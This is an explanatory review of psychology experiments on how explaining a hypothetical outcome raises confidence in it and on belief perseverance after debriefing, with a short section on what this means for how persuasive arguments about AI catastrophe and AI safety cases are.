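# How explaining a hypothesis raises confidence in it, and what this means for arguments about AI catastrophe and AI safety

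## What the explanation effect and belief perseverance are

In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross and three colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to write down why a patient might later have done something specific, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still came to think it was more likely, according to *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995).

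The explanation effect is the rise in an outcome's judged probability after a person explains why it might occur. Psychologists often call it the explanation bias, though the rise is not necessarily a mistake. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people had to explain or merely imagine a possibility, and concluded that they then express more confidence that it is true.

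Belief perseverance is the survival of all or part of a belief after someone discredits the evidence that produced it. It differs from the explanation effect, since the patient experiment had no evidence to discredit, but explanation plays a part in both. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, give the example of a scientist who learns of some fossils and works out why early humans might have lived where they were found. If the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence, the scientist's reasons, such as a river or plentiful game, are as good as before because they don't depend on the fossils, and the scientist still thinks that people probably lived there.

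In one experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that people partly kept a discredited belief even when nobody had asked them to explain anything, so explaining is not the only cause of belief perseverance. People who had written an explanation held on to the belief more strongly.

### Measuring a change in belief

Judged probability means the chance a person says an outcome has, as opposed to how often such outcomes actually happen. The notion fits the way psychologists usually think of belief. Wyer (2005), in *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change*, describes beliefs as estimates of likelihood: how likely it is that something one has learned is correct, or that an event has happened or will happen. On this view a belief can change a good deal without anyone becoming convinced of anything. A person who moves from 10% to 20% still thinks the event unlikely and has doubled its judged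 probability. (Many experimenters ask for a rating on a scale instead of a percentage, and a rating is only a rough stand-in for a probability.)

The focal hypothesis is the one possibility that a person has to explain, imagine or assess. To find out whether explaining it changed anybody's mind, an experimenter needs a control group that gets the same information and answers the same questions but doesn't explain the hypothesis. In a study by Hirt and Markman, for example, students at Indiana University read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with four answers that each had supposedly given on a test of preference for risky or cautious actions. Two of each firefighter's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the material contained no relationship between taking risks and doing well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters,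 others explained why they might make worse ones, and the control group did mathematics problems. Finally, everyone rated the true relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

The control group, who explained nothing, averaged 8.24 on a scale with a neutral point of 7, so students already leaned somewhat towards the daring firefighter. Those who explained the positive relationship averaged 10.12, or 1.9 points above the control group, and those who explained the negative one averaged 5.87, or 2.4 points below it. Measuring from the neutral point instead would make the first shift look like about three points and the second like only about one. Students who explained why there might be no relationship averaged 8.10, close to the control group, so explaining a hypothesis does not always move belief towards it.

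Research on belief perseverance needs a further step, debriefing, in which the experimenter tells participants that information they received earlier was false. Psychologists became interested in the subject partly for ethical reasons. Many experiments deceive people, for instance about how well they did at a task, and the experimenter has to correct the false impression at the end. Heuer (1999), in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, points out that this proved surprisingly hard. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave people false reports of success or failure at telling real suicide notes from invented ones, and then debriefed them thoroughly. Their impressions of their own ability persisted. Heuer describes one participant who had attributed her apparent success to her empathetic personality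 and to what she had learned from the writings of a novelist who committed suicide. After the debriefing she knew the report of her success was false, but her empathy and her reading still gave her a plausible reason to think she was good at the task.

Anderson and colleagues argue that if a debriefing shows that all the evidence behind a change in belief has no value, the belief should return to where it started. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that cautious recruits make better firefighters. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so hers are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. She then reads some case histories that she would be four times as likely to come across if the claim were true as if it were false. That factor of four is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Multiplying her odds by it gives 4 to 4, or a probability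 of 50%.

Now the experimenter reveals that the case histories were made up, and that a coin toss decided which set she would read. She was equally likely to read them whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should return to 1 to 4. If she now answers 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3, she has kept some of the confidence she gained from the case histories, even though they are not evidence for the claim.

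### Hindsight bias and motivated reasoning

Both effects are easy to confuse with hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), define this as people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that it was easier to foresee than it really was. In their example, a voter gives Barack Obama about a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008, then concludes after his victory in November that the chance in August was at least 80%. In the classic experiments, reported in Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), people who learned that an outcome had occurred saw it as having been relatively inevitable, a tendency Fischhoff named "creeping determinism".

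The voter knows how the election ended, but the people who explained a patient's suicide knew of no suicide. People in hindsight studies are also asked how probable an event was before it happened, setting aside what they have since learned, while people who explain a hypothetical event are asked how probable it is now.

Learning an outcome gives a person new information, and Roese and Vohs think it right to use that information in current decisions and in plans for the future. It is a mistake to use it to judge people who did not have it. For example, a court might see a tumour plainly on a recent X-ray and blame a doctor for missing it on an earlier one that looks clean to the naked eye. A person who has only explained something hypothetical has no new information, so on the face of it they have less excuse than the voter for becoming more confident.

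The explanation effect and hindsight bias are still related. According to Roese and Vohs, outcomes with a straightforward causal explanation produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones, and a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. So explaining an event probably affects belief in some of the same ways whether the event is hypothetical or has already happened. But hindsight bias also includes misremembering one's own earlier forecast, which the explanation effect doesn't require.

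Motivated reasoning, which means arriving at a belief because one wishes it to be true, is different and is a poor explanation of the experiments described so far. The people who explained a patient's suicide were presumably not hoping for one. Anderson and colleagues, who also used firefighters and risk-taking, wanted to see whether beliefs would persevere without strong emotional commitment, so they picked a subject in which their students had little at stake. They also randomly assigned students to evidence for a positive or a negative relationship. Some students may well have liked the idea of the daring firefighter, but random assignment would have spread them over both groups, so that preference cannot explain why the groups ended up with opposite beliefs.

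The wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out. The students had already said which relationship they saw in the case histories before they learned that the material was fictitious, so they might have stuck to their answers to avoid contradicting themselves. But Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same materials, in which beliefs persevered even though nobody had to state them before the debriefing.

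Outside the laboratory, wishful thinking and the explanation effect presumably work together. Someone who badly wants a conclusion to be true has a reason to keep explaining why it is, and each explanation may then strengthen the belief, as it can even in people who have no such wish.

### When a rise in confidence is an error

People are overconfident when their confidence is higher than the evidence or their record of being right supports. A rise in confidence does not by itself show overconfidence. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 20% of the time and a person estimates its probability at 5%. While spending ten minutes explaining how it might happen, the person notices a cause they had not considered and raises the estimate to 15%. This is an explanation effect, and it makes the estimate more accurate.

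Anderson and colleagues allow for something similar even after a debriefing. Worthless data might lead someone to appreciate a mechanism that could have produced it, or to recall other evidence that is still sound but that they had given too little weight. Some lasting change in belief may then be appropriate, so Anderson and colleagues don't call every case of perseverance unreasonable. While reading the invented histories, the woman in the example above who stopped at 40% might have remembered a real firefighter she once knew.

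One way to detect an error is to compare confidence with accuracy. If people's confidence is appropriate, about 70% of the answers they give a 70% chance of being right will be right, and the same will hold at other levels of confidence. A National Academies report on intelligence analysis calls this good calibration. People are often poorly calibrated. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite research in which people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they were absolutely certain of, and had been willing to stake money on their certainty. To attribute such overconfidence to explaining, one would have to show that people who explain are worse calibrated than people who do not.

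Sieck (1999) found something fairly close to that. People judged how well pairs of stories matched, where some pairs were truly analogous and others were alike only on the surface. Those who gave reasons for their judgments rated the matches as sounder than a control group did, and they were worse at telling the true analogies from the surface resemblances. But people who simply wrote out what they remembered of the stories also gave higher ratings, so the increase was not specific to giving reasons. Also, rating how well two stories match is not quite the same as stating one's confidence.

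Researchers can count right answers only when the answers are known. When they aren't, researchers can still test for error by dividing people at random, giving them all the same information, and having them explain opposite things. In the study by Hirt and Markman, one explanation pushed the average above the control group's 8.24 and the other pushed it below. The true relationship cannot be both higher and lower than 8.24, so at least one group had moved away from the truth. Anderson and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that their students made errors, because they could lead students equally easily into either of two beliefs that could not both be correct. The comparison doesn't show which group went wrong, or that any particular person did, since that person may have had good private reasons for the change.

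### The question about AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe in detail how AI systems could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Others, and sometimes the same writers, describe how people could keep such systems safe. The most formal of these descriptions is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. At their most ambitious, both kinds of account explain outcomes that nobody has observed, and there are no past cases to check anyone's confidence against. Tešić and Hahn, summing up earlier research, write that providing an explanation for an event consistently increases confidence in it. A reader who finds either kind of account convincing may therefore be responding to good reasons, to the mere experience of having followed an explanation, or to both. Knowing how much of the persuasion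 comes from that experience would not settle whether a catastrophe is likely, since people can believe a true claim for poor reasons. The experiments with patients and firefighters do not directly show how much does, because the people in them constructed the explanations themselves, while most people who meet an argument about AI receive it from someone else.

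## Experiments in which people explain an outcome they know is hypothetical

### Psychiatric patients and a presidential election

*Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (Ross, Lepper and colleagues, 1977) reports experiments in which participants read a patient's case history and explained a later event, such as a suicide. In one version, participants thought the event had really happened. After they explained it, the experimenters told them that it was invented and that nobody knew anything about the patient's later life. In the other version, participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. Explaining an event made it seem more likely in both versions.

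The result of the second version is more surprising, because people in it never believed that the patient had committed suicide. They had only the case history and their own explanation. People in the first version did believe it for a time, and they may simply have had trouble putting it out of their minds.

A detailed case history can support explanations of very different outcomes. Someone explaining a suicide might point to the patient's loneliness, while someone explaining a contribution to the Peace Corps might say that the same loneliness made the patient want to be useful to others. A person who writes only one of these plausible explanations may not notice how easily the history would have supported the other.

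Explaining how an event might happen usually involves imagining it, so it is hard to know which of the two makes people think the event more likely. Carroll (1978) tried to separate them in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the victory they imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

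Carroll got a similar result when 93 undergraduates imagined how a college football team that had won the previous championship would do that season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season, than those who imagined a bad one. As before, explaining the outcome added nothing to the effect of imagining it. Carroll concluded that people had relied on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely the more easily it comes to mind.

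These experiments are good evidence that imagining an outcome can be enough to make people judge it more likely, but weaker evidence that explaining it adds nothing. If about half of the 97 students had to explain the result as well as imagine it, the extra effect of explaining would have had to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more for Carroll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.5 medium-sized, so Carroll could easily have missed a medium-sized effect. Some of the students who only had to imagine the result probably also came up with explanations. Ford had pardoned Richard Nixon and trailed in the polls for much of the year, so a student picturing a Ford victory might well have wondered how Ford had managed it.

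Carroll mainly compared people who imagined opposite outcomes, which makes it hard to say how much each group's estimates changed. Suppose students who imagined a Carter victory gave him a 60% chance, and those who imagined a Ford victory gave Carter 50%. If students who imagined nothing would have said 55%, both groups' estimates shifted by five points. If they would have said 50%, only imagining a Carter victory had an effect.

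The firefighter study by Hirt and Markman, which did have a control group, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The two shifts were about a sixth and a fifth of the length of the rating scale. These are substantial changes for a short writing task, though most of the students had probably never thought about the subject before.

### Expectations about oneself

When people explain a hypothetical event in their own future, the explanation might affect what happens. In *The Effects of Explaining Hypothetical Future Events* (1981), Steven Sherman and three colleagues told people they would soon be solving anagrams and asked them to explain a hypothetical success or failure at the task. People who explained a success thought they were more likely to succeed, and the explanations also affected how well people actually did.

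This makes the higher expectations harder to criticise. If explaining a success helps someone solve more anagrams, that person is right to expect to solve more. Perhaps people who explained a success remembered being good at word games and tried harder, while those who explained a failure gave up sooner. In the patient experiments, explaining an outcome could not make it more likely.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter also studied people's expectations about themselves, in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982). They asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. According to Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, people in each case came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Wishful thinking probably doesn't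 explain the arrest result, since hardly anyone wants to be arrested, though it might explain the contest result.

Gregory and colleagues then tested the method outside the laboratory, with homeowners in an area where cable television was new. They told some homeowners about the benefits of cable and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. When the homeowners later had the chance to subscribe, about 47% of those who had imagined having cable did so, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about it.

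A difference of 27 percentage points is very large, and the decision cost people money. But it is not clear how much of the difference came from a change in how likely people thought they were to buy cable. Imagining an evening of good television could make people want cable more, and so make them more likely to buy it, without first changing that estimate. The experiment is good evidence that imagining an outcome can change behaviour, but only indirect evidence that it changes belief.

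Hirt and Markman cite another study of behaviour, by R. T. Sherman and Anderson (1987), on people starting psychotherapy. Clients who imagined and explained staying in therapy for several sessions were less likely to drop out early. As with the anagrams, the person explaining the event largely controlled whether it happened.

### When the effect is weaker or reversed

Sherman and colleagues tested what happens when people try to imagine an event that is hard to picture. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that are harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Trying to imagine having the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when they were hard to picture.

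Asking people to think about a possibility doesn't automatically make them believe in it more. The effect seems to depend on how easily they can do it, and someone who struggles may take the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. If this is true of explaining as well as imagining, experimenters will tend to find larger effects when they choose events that are easy to explain. A psychiatric patient's suicide is easy to explain, and a patient's decision to join the Peace Corps is only a little harder.

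Blyth (1981), in *The Evidence and Mechanisms Employed in Intuitive Hypothesis Testing*, thinks that people in the firefighter experiments held on to their beliefs about risk-taking because they could remember examples that supported them. Blyth expects that if the experimenters had instead suggested that hair colour affects firefighting ability, people would have dropped the idea as soon as they learned that the material was fictitious. Blyth did not test this prediction, but it seems very plausible.

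Carroll's football experiment shows that even when imagining an outcome makes people expect it more, the effect can be narrow. Students who imagined a good season became more likely to predict a bowl invitation, but they did not predict a better record. This is odd, because teams usually get bowl invitations by winning a lot of games. Perhaps students who imagined a good season pictured a bowl invitation, which is a vivid event, but few pictured a particular number of wins. Or students may already have had some idea of how many games the team would win, since it was the previous champion, and had thought less about bowl games.

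Another sports study, *Social Explanation* (1983), by Sherman, Zehner and colleagues, examined the timing of the explanation and what people recalled when they made their predictions. Hirt and Sherman then examined what people already knew, in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Explaining Hypothetical Events* (1985). All three factors limited the effect, so we shouldn't expect an explanation to influence everyone equally. Timing could matter because people who know in advance that they will have to explain a home victory can look for the home team's strengths while reading about the match, while people who learn this only afterwards have to rely on what they remember.

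In *Belief Perseverance, Biased Assimilation, and Covariation Detection* (1992), Anderson and Kellam asked people to explain a hypothetical relationship and then showed them new data about it. People's general beliefs followed the data, but the earlier explanation still affected some of their specific predictions. This is fairly reassuring because it suggests that an explanation has the most influence when people have little other evidence. However, an experimenter who asks only about the general belief could miss the remaining effect.

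### Whether participants were taking a hint

People in experiments often try to work out what the researcher wants. A sceptic might attribute all of these results to the resulting pressure, which psychologists call experimental demand. A student who has just had to explain why a patient might commit suicide could easily guess that the researcher wants a high estimate of the chance of suicide. Carroll's finding that imagining an outcome works as well as explaining it doesn't rule this out, because a request to imagine a Carter victory is as much of a hint as a request to explain one.

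Some of the results are hard to explain as participants trying to please the experimenter. For people asked to imagine a good football season, the most obvious way to please would be to predict a good record, but Carroll found no effect on that prediction. The students who explained why risk-taking and success as a firefighter might be unrelated should have moved towards that answer, but their ratings stayed close to the control group's. A wish to please also doesn't easily explain why imagining a disease with unfamiliar symptoms would make people think they were less likely to catch it.

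The studies of behaviour make it unlikely that participants were merely reporting beliefs they didn't hold. Few people would pay for cable television to please a researcher who had once asked them to imagine it. Solving more anagrams takes ability as well as willingness, although a person who wanted to confirm a hypothesis about failure could stop trying. But behaviour can change for reasons other than belief, as the cable example shows.

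Hirt and Markman also mention earlier arguments and data against demand, but these concerned people who had to consider the opposite of what they believed. Whether demand contributes to the effect of a single explanation therefore remains unsettled by that work.

A subtler version of the objection is that participants may have taken the request as information, even if they had no wish to please anyone. If a psychologist who knows a lot about patients asks why this one might commit suicide, a participant could reasonably suspect that similar patients sometimes do. The participant would then sincerely raise the estimate, for a decent reason unrelated to the explanation. In one version of their experiment, Ross and colleagues told people that nobody knew what had become of the patient. That rules out a hint based on the patient's actual fate, but not one based on knowledge of similar patients.

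An experimenter could deal with this by drawing the event out of a hat in front of the participant. The problem is smaller in Carroll's election study, because students in 1976 had no reason to think a psychologist knew more than journalists did about who would win. Demand probably inflated some of the ratings, especially those people gave immediately after explaining, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

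### What the experiments can establish

The main strength of these studies is that experimenters decide at random who explains what. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance can account for, something about the task must have caused the difference. Outside the laboratory, people who can explain how an event might happen usually differ in many ways from people who can't, and they may have become interested in explaining it because they already thought it likely.

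A difference in averages gives little information about individuals. If the average estimate rises by five percentage points, everyone may have raised their estimate by five points, or one person in ten may have raised theirs by 50 while the rest didn't change theirs at all. The second would be more worrying for anyone concerned about people convincing themselves of things by explaining them.

It is also harder to judge whether the estimates became less accurate. Carter won the election, so the students who had imagined a Carter victory looked like the better forecasters. But this was only because of the group they happened to be in, and the other group would have looked better if Ford had won.

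As with the firefighters, comparing groups that explained different things can reveal an error even when nobody knows the outcome. If the groups give probabilities, the comparison can also show how large the error is. Suppose a patient will do exactly one of four things, and a control group gives them probabilities that add up to 100%. Four other groups each explain a different one of the four and give it a probability ten points higher than the control group did. Those four probabilities add up to 140%, so at least one must be too high, and together they are too high by 40 points.

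Blyth warns against calling people irrational whenever their judgments differ from what the experimenter's materials support, because people also use what they already know. Blyth notes that people's judgments follow statistical rules fairly well for things like poker chips or flashing lights, but less well for personalities and other familiar matters. On this view, the disagreement often comes from prior knowledge rather than bad reasoning.

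Prior knowledge can still mislead people, as one of Blyth's own examples shows. In an experiment by Chapman and Chapman (1967), people saw 30 pairs, each pairing a patient's response to an inkblot with the patient's symptoms. The responses and symptoms were uncorrelated, but people reported the correlations they would have expected. They might have had good reasons to expect these correlations, but the question was about the 30 pairs they saw, and they answered it incorrectly.

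Most of these experiments measured beliefs soon after the explanation, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. However, Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Anderson (1983) in which people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. The homeowners who subscribed to cable did so some time after imagining it, but subscribing doesn't show that they still held a changed belief.

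The experiments provide even less evidence about strongly held beliefs. Participants were mostly students, and they mostly judged strangers, sports teams or unfamiliar tasks. The election study comes closest to an exception, since many of Carroll's students must have preferred one candidate. But Carroll asked who would win, not who deserved to, and a loyal Ford supporter can expect Carter to win without giving up a strongly held belief. Ten minutes of explaining might have less effect on a belief that someone has defended for years.

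There seems to be no modern replication of the patient, election or cable television experiments with a large sample and an analysis fixed in advance. This matters because the early samples were small and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. However, several groups of researchers found the effect over nearly two decades, using different materials, and Tešić and Hahn more recently found that confidence also rises when people receive an explanation from someone else. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence about its usual size.

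## Experiments that discredit the evidence after a belief has formed

In experiments on belief perseverance, researchers give participants evidence and later discredit it, whereas the people who explained a hypothetical suicide or imagined a Carter victory had no evidence to give up. If groups that saw opposite evidence still disagree after the debriefing, something other than the evidence is sustaining their disagreement. It has been harder to show that explanation is the cause.

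### False scores on a test of empathy

In their 1975 experiments, Ross and colleagues asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The task was supposed to measure sensitivity to others, but the scores were unrelated to the participants' answers. According to Greenspan and Loftus's *What happens after debriefing?* (2021), the researchers chose at random whether to tell each participant that she had done better than the average student, worse, or about as well.

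The experimenter then told some participants that the scores were random and that nobody's answers had affected them, which Ross and colleagues call an outcome debriefing. Other participants had a process debriefing, in which the experimenter also discussed perseverance.

Even after the outcome debriefing, women who had been told they succeeded rated their ability higher and expected to do better at the task in future than women who had been told they failed. The process debriefing generally got rid of people's mistaken impressions of themselves.

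In one of the experiments, observers watched the participant get her score and then overheard her debriefing. After an outcome debriefing, they also kept a distorted view of her ability. The observers had no pride to protect and had not felt the pleasure of doing well, so neither can be the whole cause of perseverance. They could still have come up with explanations for her score, for instance that she seemed thoughtful and read the notes slowly.

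Self-esteem does seem to have some effect on how much of a discredited impression people keep. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, describes an experiment by Guenther and Alicke (2008) that compared people who received false feedback with observers. When the experimenters retracted praise, both groups kept the false impression to the same degree. When they retracted criticism, the people criticised kept less of it than the observers did. So wanting to think well of oneself can weaken a false impression after it is discredited, but the impression can persist without that motive.

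An outcome debriefing also doesn't tell a participant how well she really did. Miketta mentions McFarland, Cheam and Buehler's (2007) suggestion that people keep wondering about their real score and use the false one as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. A participant told that she got nearly everything right would then still estimate her score as fairly high. If this is correct, part of the effect comes from having seen a particular number and has little to do with explanation.

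### Why describing perseverance might help

A process debriefing might work because it shows people that they built their reasons to fit a false score. It might also work because most people want to avoid a mistake that a psychologist has just described to them. People trying to avoid it would give more modest ratings even if their private opinions hadn't changed.

Greenspan and Loftus's own experiments tested people about a week later, when the wish to please had probably faded. Participants saw an event and then came across false details about it. One question, for example, mentioned a woman's red jacket when the jacket was grey. After an ordinary debriefing, some people still remembered the false details as true. A longer debriefing that explained how memory errors arise worked better. When it also named the specific false details, the effect of the misinformation disappeared.

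This suggests that a general warning about human error may be less effective than a specific correction. But the colour of a jacket is a simple fact, and a person may have a genuine memory that it was grey, whereas a woman who wants to know how empathetic she is has nothing as definite to rely on.

Feelings may be even harder to undo than beliefs. Miketta ran five studies in which people received threatening feedback about themselves, and found that debriefing did not undo the harm to their well-being, some of which lasted a day or longer. In other experiments, people felt worse after supposed fellow players left them out of a virtual ball game, and the type of debriefing reputed to be most effective did not significantly help. Someone can fully accept that the other players were not real and still feel a bit low, without holding any false belief. Some psychologists think that such feelings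 also sustain discredited beliefs, but the results for observers in the suicide-note experiments make it unlikely that this is the main cause.

Ethics boards require debriefing, but researchers have done little to test it. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, published in 2024, still calls the evidence that it works scant.

### The first firefighter experiment

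Anderson and colleagues tested whether general beliefs about the world persevere, as beliefs about a particular person's ability do. In their first experiment, 60 of 70 Stanford undergraduates read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, along with five answers each had supposedly given on the test of risky and cautious choices. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of these students and the cautious one for the other half. All 60 then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found between risk-taking and success.

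Forty of the 60 students then read a detailed debriefing. They learned that chance had decided which relationship they would see, and that the experimenters had invented either the firefighters' records or their test answers to produce it. The experimenters added that they did not know the true relationship, and asked the students to answer the remaining questions from their own beliefs. The other 20 students received no debriefing. A control group of ten never learned which firefighter had done well and did not explain anything.

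For the easiest of the three belief measures to interpret, participants estimated what percentage of the time highly successful firefighters would choose the risky option on the test, and what percentage of the time failed ones would. Anderson and colleagues call the difference "perceived criterion validity" because it reflects how well a person thinks the test identifies good firefighters. It ranges from 100 to −100, and zero means the person thinks the test is useless for that purpose.

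Without a debriefing, students who had seen a positive relationship averaged 51.8 and those who had seen a negative one averaged −14.2, a gap of 66 points. With a debriefing, the averages were 36.0 and −1.3, a gap of 37.3. The debriefing should have closed the gap completely, but 57% of it remained. The other two measures were predictions about four new trainees and about five new test questions, and about 71% of the gap remained on each.

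After the debriefing, the students who had explained why caution helps averaged −1.3. Anderson and colleagues say that these students continued to believe in a negative relationship, which is not quite right, because on average they believed in hardly any relationship. But the experiment had still probably changed their view. The control group, who knew nothing of the case histories, averaged 25.5, which means they expected successful firefighters to take more risks. The debriefed students were 27 points below that, and without the experiment they would probably have believed in a positive relationship too.

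Anderson and colleagues also write that the beliefs survived "virtually intact", because the reduction after debriefing was not statistically significant. This overstates the result. Only 20 students went without a debriefing, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction. The test statistics for all three measures combined imply that about two thirds of the gap survived. That is a lot for a belief based on two invented firefighters, but the debriefing probably did have some effect.

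### The second firefighter experiment

Everyone who read the case histories in the first experiment also explained them, so it could not show whether explaining made any difference. In the second, Anderson and colleagues varied whether students gave an explanation. They divided 60 students into six groups of ten. Three groups saw a positive relationship and three saw a negative one. Some students explained the relationship and were then debriefed, some were debriefed without explaining anything, and some neither explained it nor were debriefed. This time, students learned in the debriefing that everything about the two firefighters was fictitious.

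Students who were not debriefed averaged 54.0 on perceived criterion validity if they had seen a positive relationship and −57.4 if they had seen a negative one, a gap of 111.4 points. The table shows the corresponding gap for each measure and treatment. The largest possible gap is 200 points on the two percentage measures and 8 points on the predictions about trainees.

| Gap between the positive and negative groups | No debriefing, no explanation | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing only |
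|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived criterion validity | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Predictions about four new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Predictions about five new test questions | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |

On perceived criterion validity, about 67% of the gap remained among students who had explained the relationship, compared with 48% among those who had not. Explaining seems to have added 20.8 points to the remaining gap. All of this increase came from the students who saw a negative relationship. Those who saw a positive one averaged 39.0 with an explanation and 39.5 without.

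Anderson and colleagues tested whether the added effect could be due to chance by calculating F, which grows as the differences between groups increase relative to the variation within them. For a composite of the three measures, F was 7.86. If explaining made no difference, a value that high would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. For perceived criterion validity alone, F was 1.71, and a value that high would occur in about one in five. The 20.8 therefore has a margin of error of about 32 points either way, so explaining might have added a great deal on this measure or nothing.

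The composite is the fairer test because averaging several questions reduces noise. The test statistics imply that about three quarters of the composite gap remained among students who had explained the relationship, compared with about two fifths among those who had not. This difference is large, but it is based on only 40 people.

Results from such small groups can vary widely between experiments. Students who explained the relationship and were then debriefed ended up 37 points apart in the first experiment and 74 points apart in the second. Both experiments used students from the same university and the same case histories, and the debriefing in the second was, if anything, more thorough.

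Among students who were debriefed but not asked to explain anything, the composite gap was still highly significant (F = 19.24), but the gap in predictions about new trainees was small and not significant. Anderson and colleagues think that people often look for causes without being asked, so some of these students may have explained the relationship to themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment gives no way to check it.

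The second experiment also can't show whether explaining made the belief more resistant to correction, because no group explained the relationship and then went without a debriefing. Suppose that explaining adds 20.8 points to the gap on perceived criterion validity whether or not a debriefing follows. Explainers with no debriefing would then have been 132.2 points apart, and the debriefing would have removed 57.9 points, the same amount as for everyone else. In that case explaining would have made the belief stronger to begin with, as it does with hypothetical outcomes, but no more resistant to correction.

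The first experiment did include explainers who had no debriefing, and their gap of 66 points was much smaller than the 111.4 points among the non-explainers in the second. The comparison gives no sign that explaining strengthened the belief beforehand, but relying on it would be unwise because similar groups in the two experiments differed by a factor of two.

### Whether the students believed the debriefing

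When Anderson and colleagues interviewed their students at the end, all of them could describe the debriefing accurately, and none expressed any suspicion that it was untrue. Such suspicion would have given them a good reason to keep their beliefs, and Greenspan and Loftus note that people who have just learned of one deception may well expect another. The students simply thought that the relationship they had studied was the correct one, and that what happened to the two invented firefighters had little to do with it.

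Several students worried for the experimenters because they thought the opposite group had been given an implausible relationship. One student in a positive group said that nobody could be persuaded that the true relationship was negative, although students at the same university who were given the opposite material were being persuaded of this.

These interviews make it unlikely that the students kept their beliefs because they distrusted the experimenter, though a polite student might have hidden her distrust. The students had come to think that the relationship was obvious and no longer recognized where the idea had come from, so as far as they could tell, they were not relying on the discredited evidence.

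### What people wrote in their explanations

Some evidence for the role of explanation came by accident, because some students in the first experiment misunderstood the task. Anderson and colleagues wanted students to say why risk-taking and success might be connected, and many did. Those who had seen a positive relationship often described a brave firefighter rushing into a burning building to save people while a timid colleague stood by. Those who had seen a negative one described a firefighter who weighs the risks before acting, and a reckless one who endangers everybody. The students who misunderstood merely restated the material, saying that the better firefighter had chosen more, or fewer, of the risky options.

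A story about a burning building is as plausible after the debriefing as before it, whereas a summary of two people's answers is useless as evidence once students learn that the people were fictitious. Students who had offered a general cause should therefore have kept more of their belief, and they did, with a highly significant correlation. Students who only restated the material had spent as much time and effort on their page, but they did not seem to keep any more of their belief as a result.

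However, the students chose what kind of explanation to write. Someone who already suspected that firefighters need to be daring would find it easier to explain why, and would also be more likely to keep believing it after the debriefing. The correlation could therefore appear even if writing the explanation did not affect anyone's beliefs.

In the second experiment the correlation was in the same direction but weaker, and not significant. Only 20 students had written explanations before a debriefing, half as many as in the first experiment, so the nonsignificant result is only weak evidence against the first finding. The two correlations did not differ significantly, and their weighted average was highly significant.

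In *Abstract and Concrete Data in the Perseverance of Social Theories* (1983), Anderson still found extra confidence after a week, which suggests that people were not just repeating a recent answer. A week may also be long enough for people to forget some of the debriefing while still remembering their own explanation. If so, perseverance would be more of a problem outside the laboratory than a same-day test suggests.

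### People who knew in advance that the score was false

Anderson and colleagues think that people explain the evidence while they believe it, and that the explanation remains after the evidence is discredited. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) challenged this in *The Transparency of Denial*. They told people in advance that the feedback they would receive was false, but it still influenced people's estimates of how well they had performed.

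This is awkward for the explanation account, because people who know that a score is false have nothing to explain. Anderson and colleagues suppose that people make the effort to construct an explanation only when something striking or unexpected has happened, and a score they already know to be meaningless is neither. Strictly speaking, the result isn't belief perseverance, because these people never believed the score in the first place. But if false feedback can have a similar influence on people who never believed it, some of what looks like perseverance after a debriefing may have the same cause.

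Wegner and colleagues attribute both results to the way people remember denials. To understand the statement "your high score was false", a person has to think about having a high score. She then remembers both the idea of the high score and a note that it isn't true. When she later estimates her ability, the idea may come to mind and affect her answer, while the note does little to counteract it. The denial should have about the same effect whether it comes before or after the score, because she remembers the same two things either way. On this account, the false score can affect her estimate even if she never tried to explain it.

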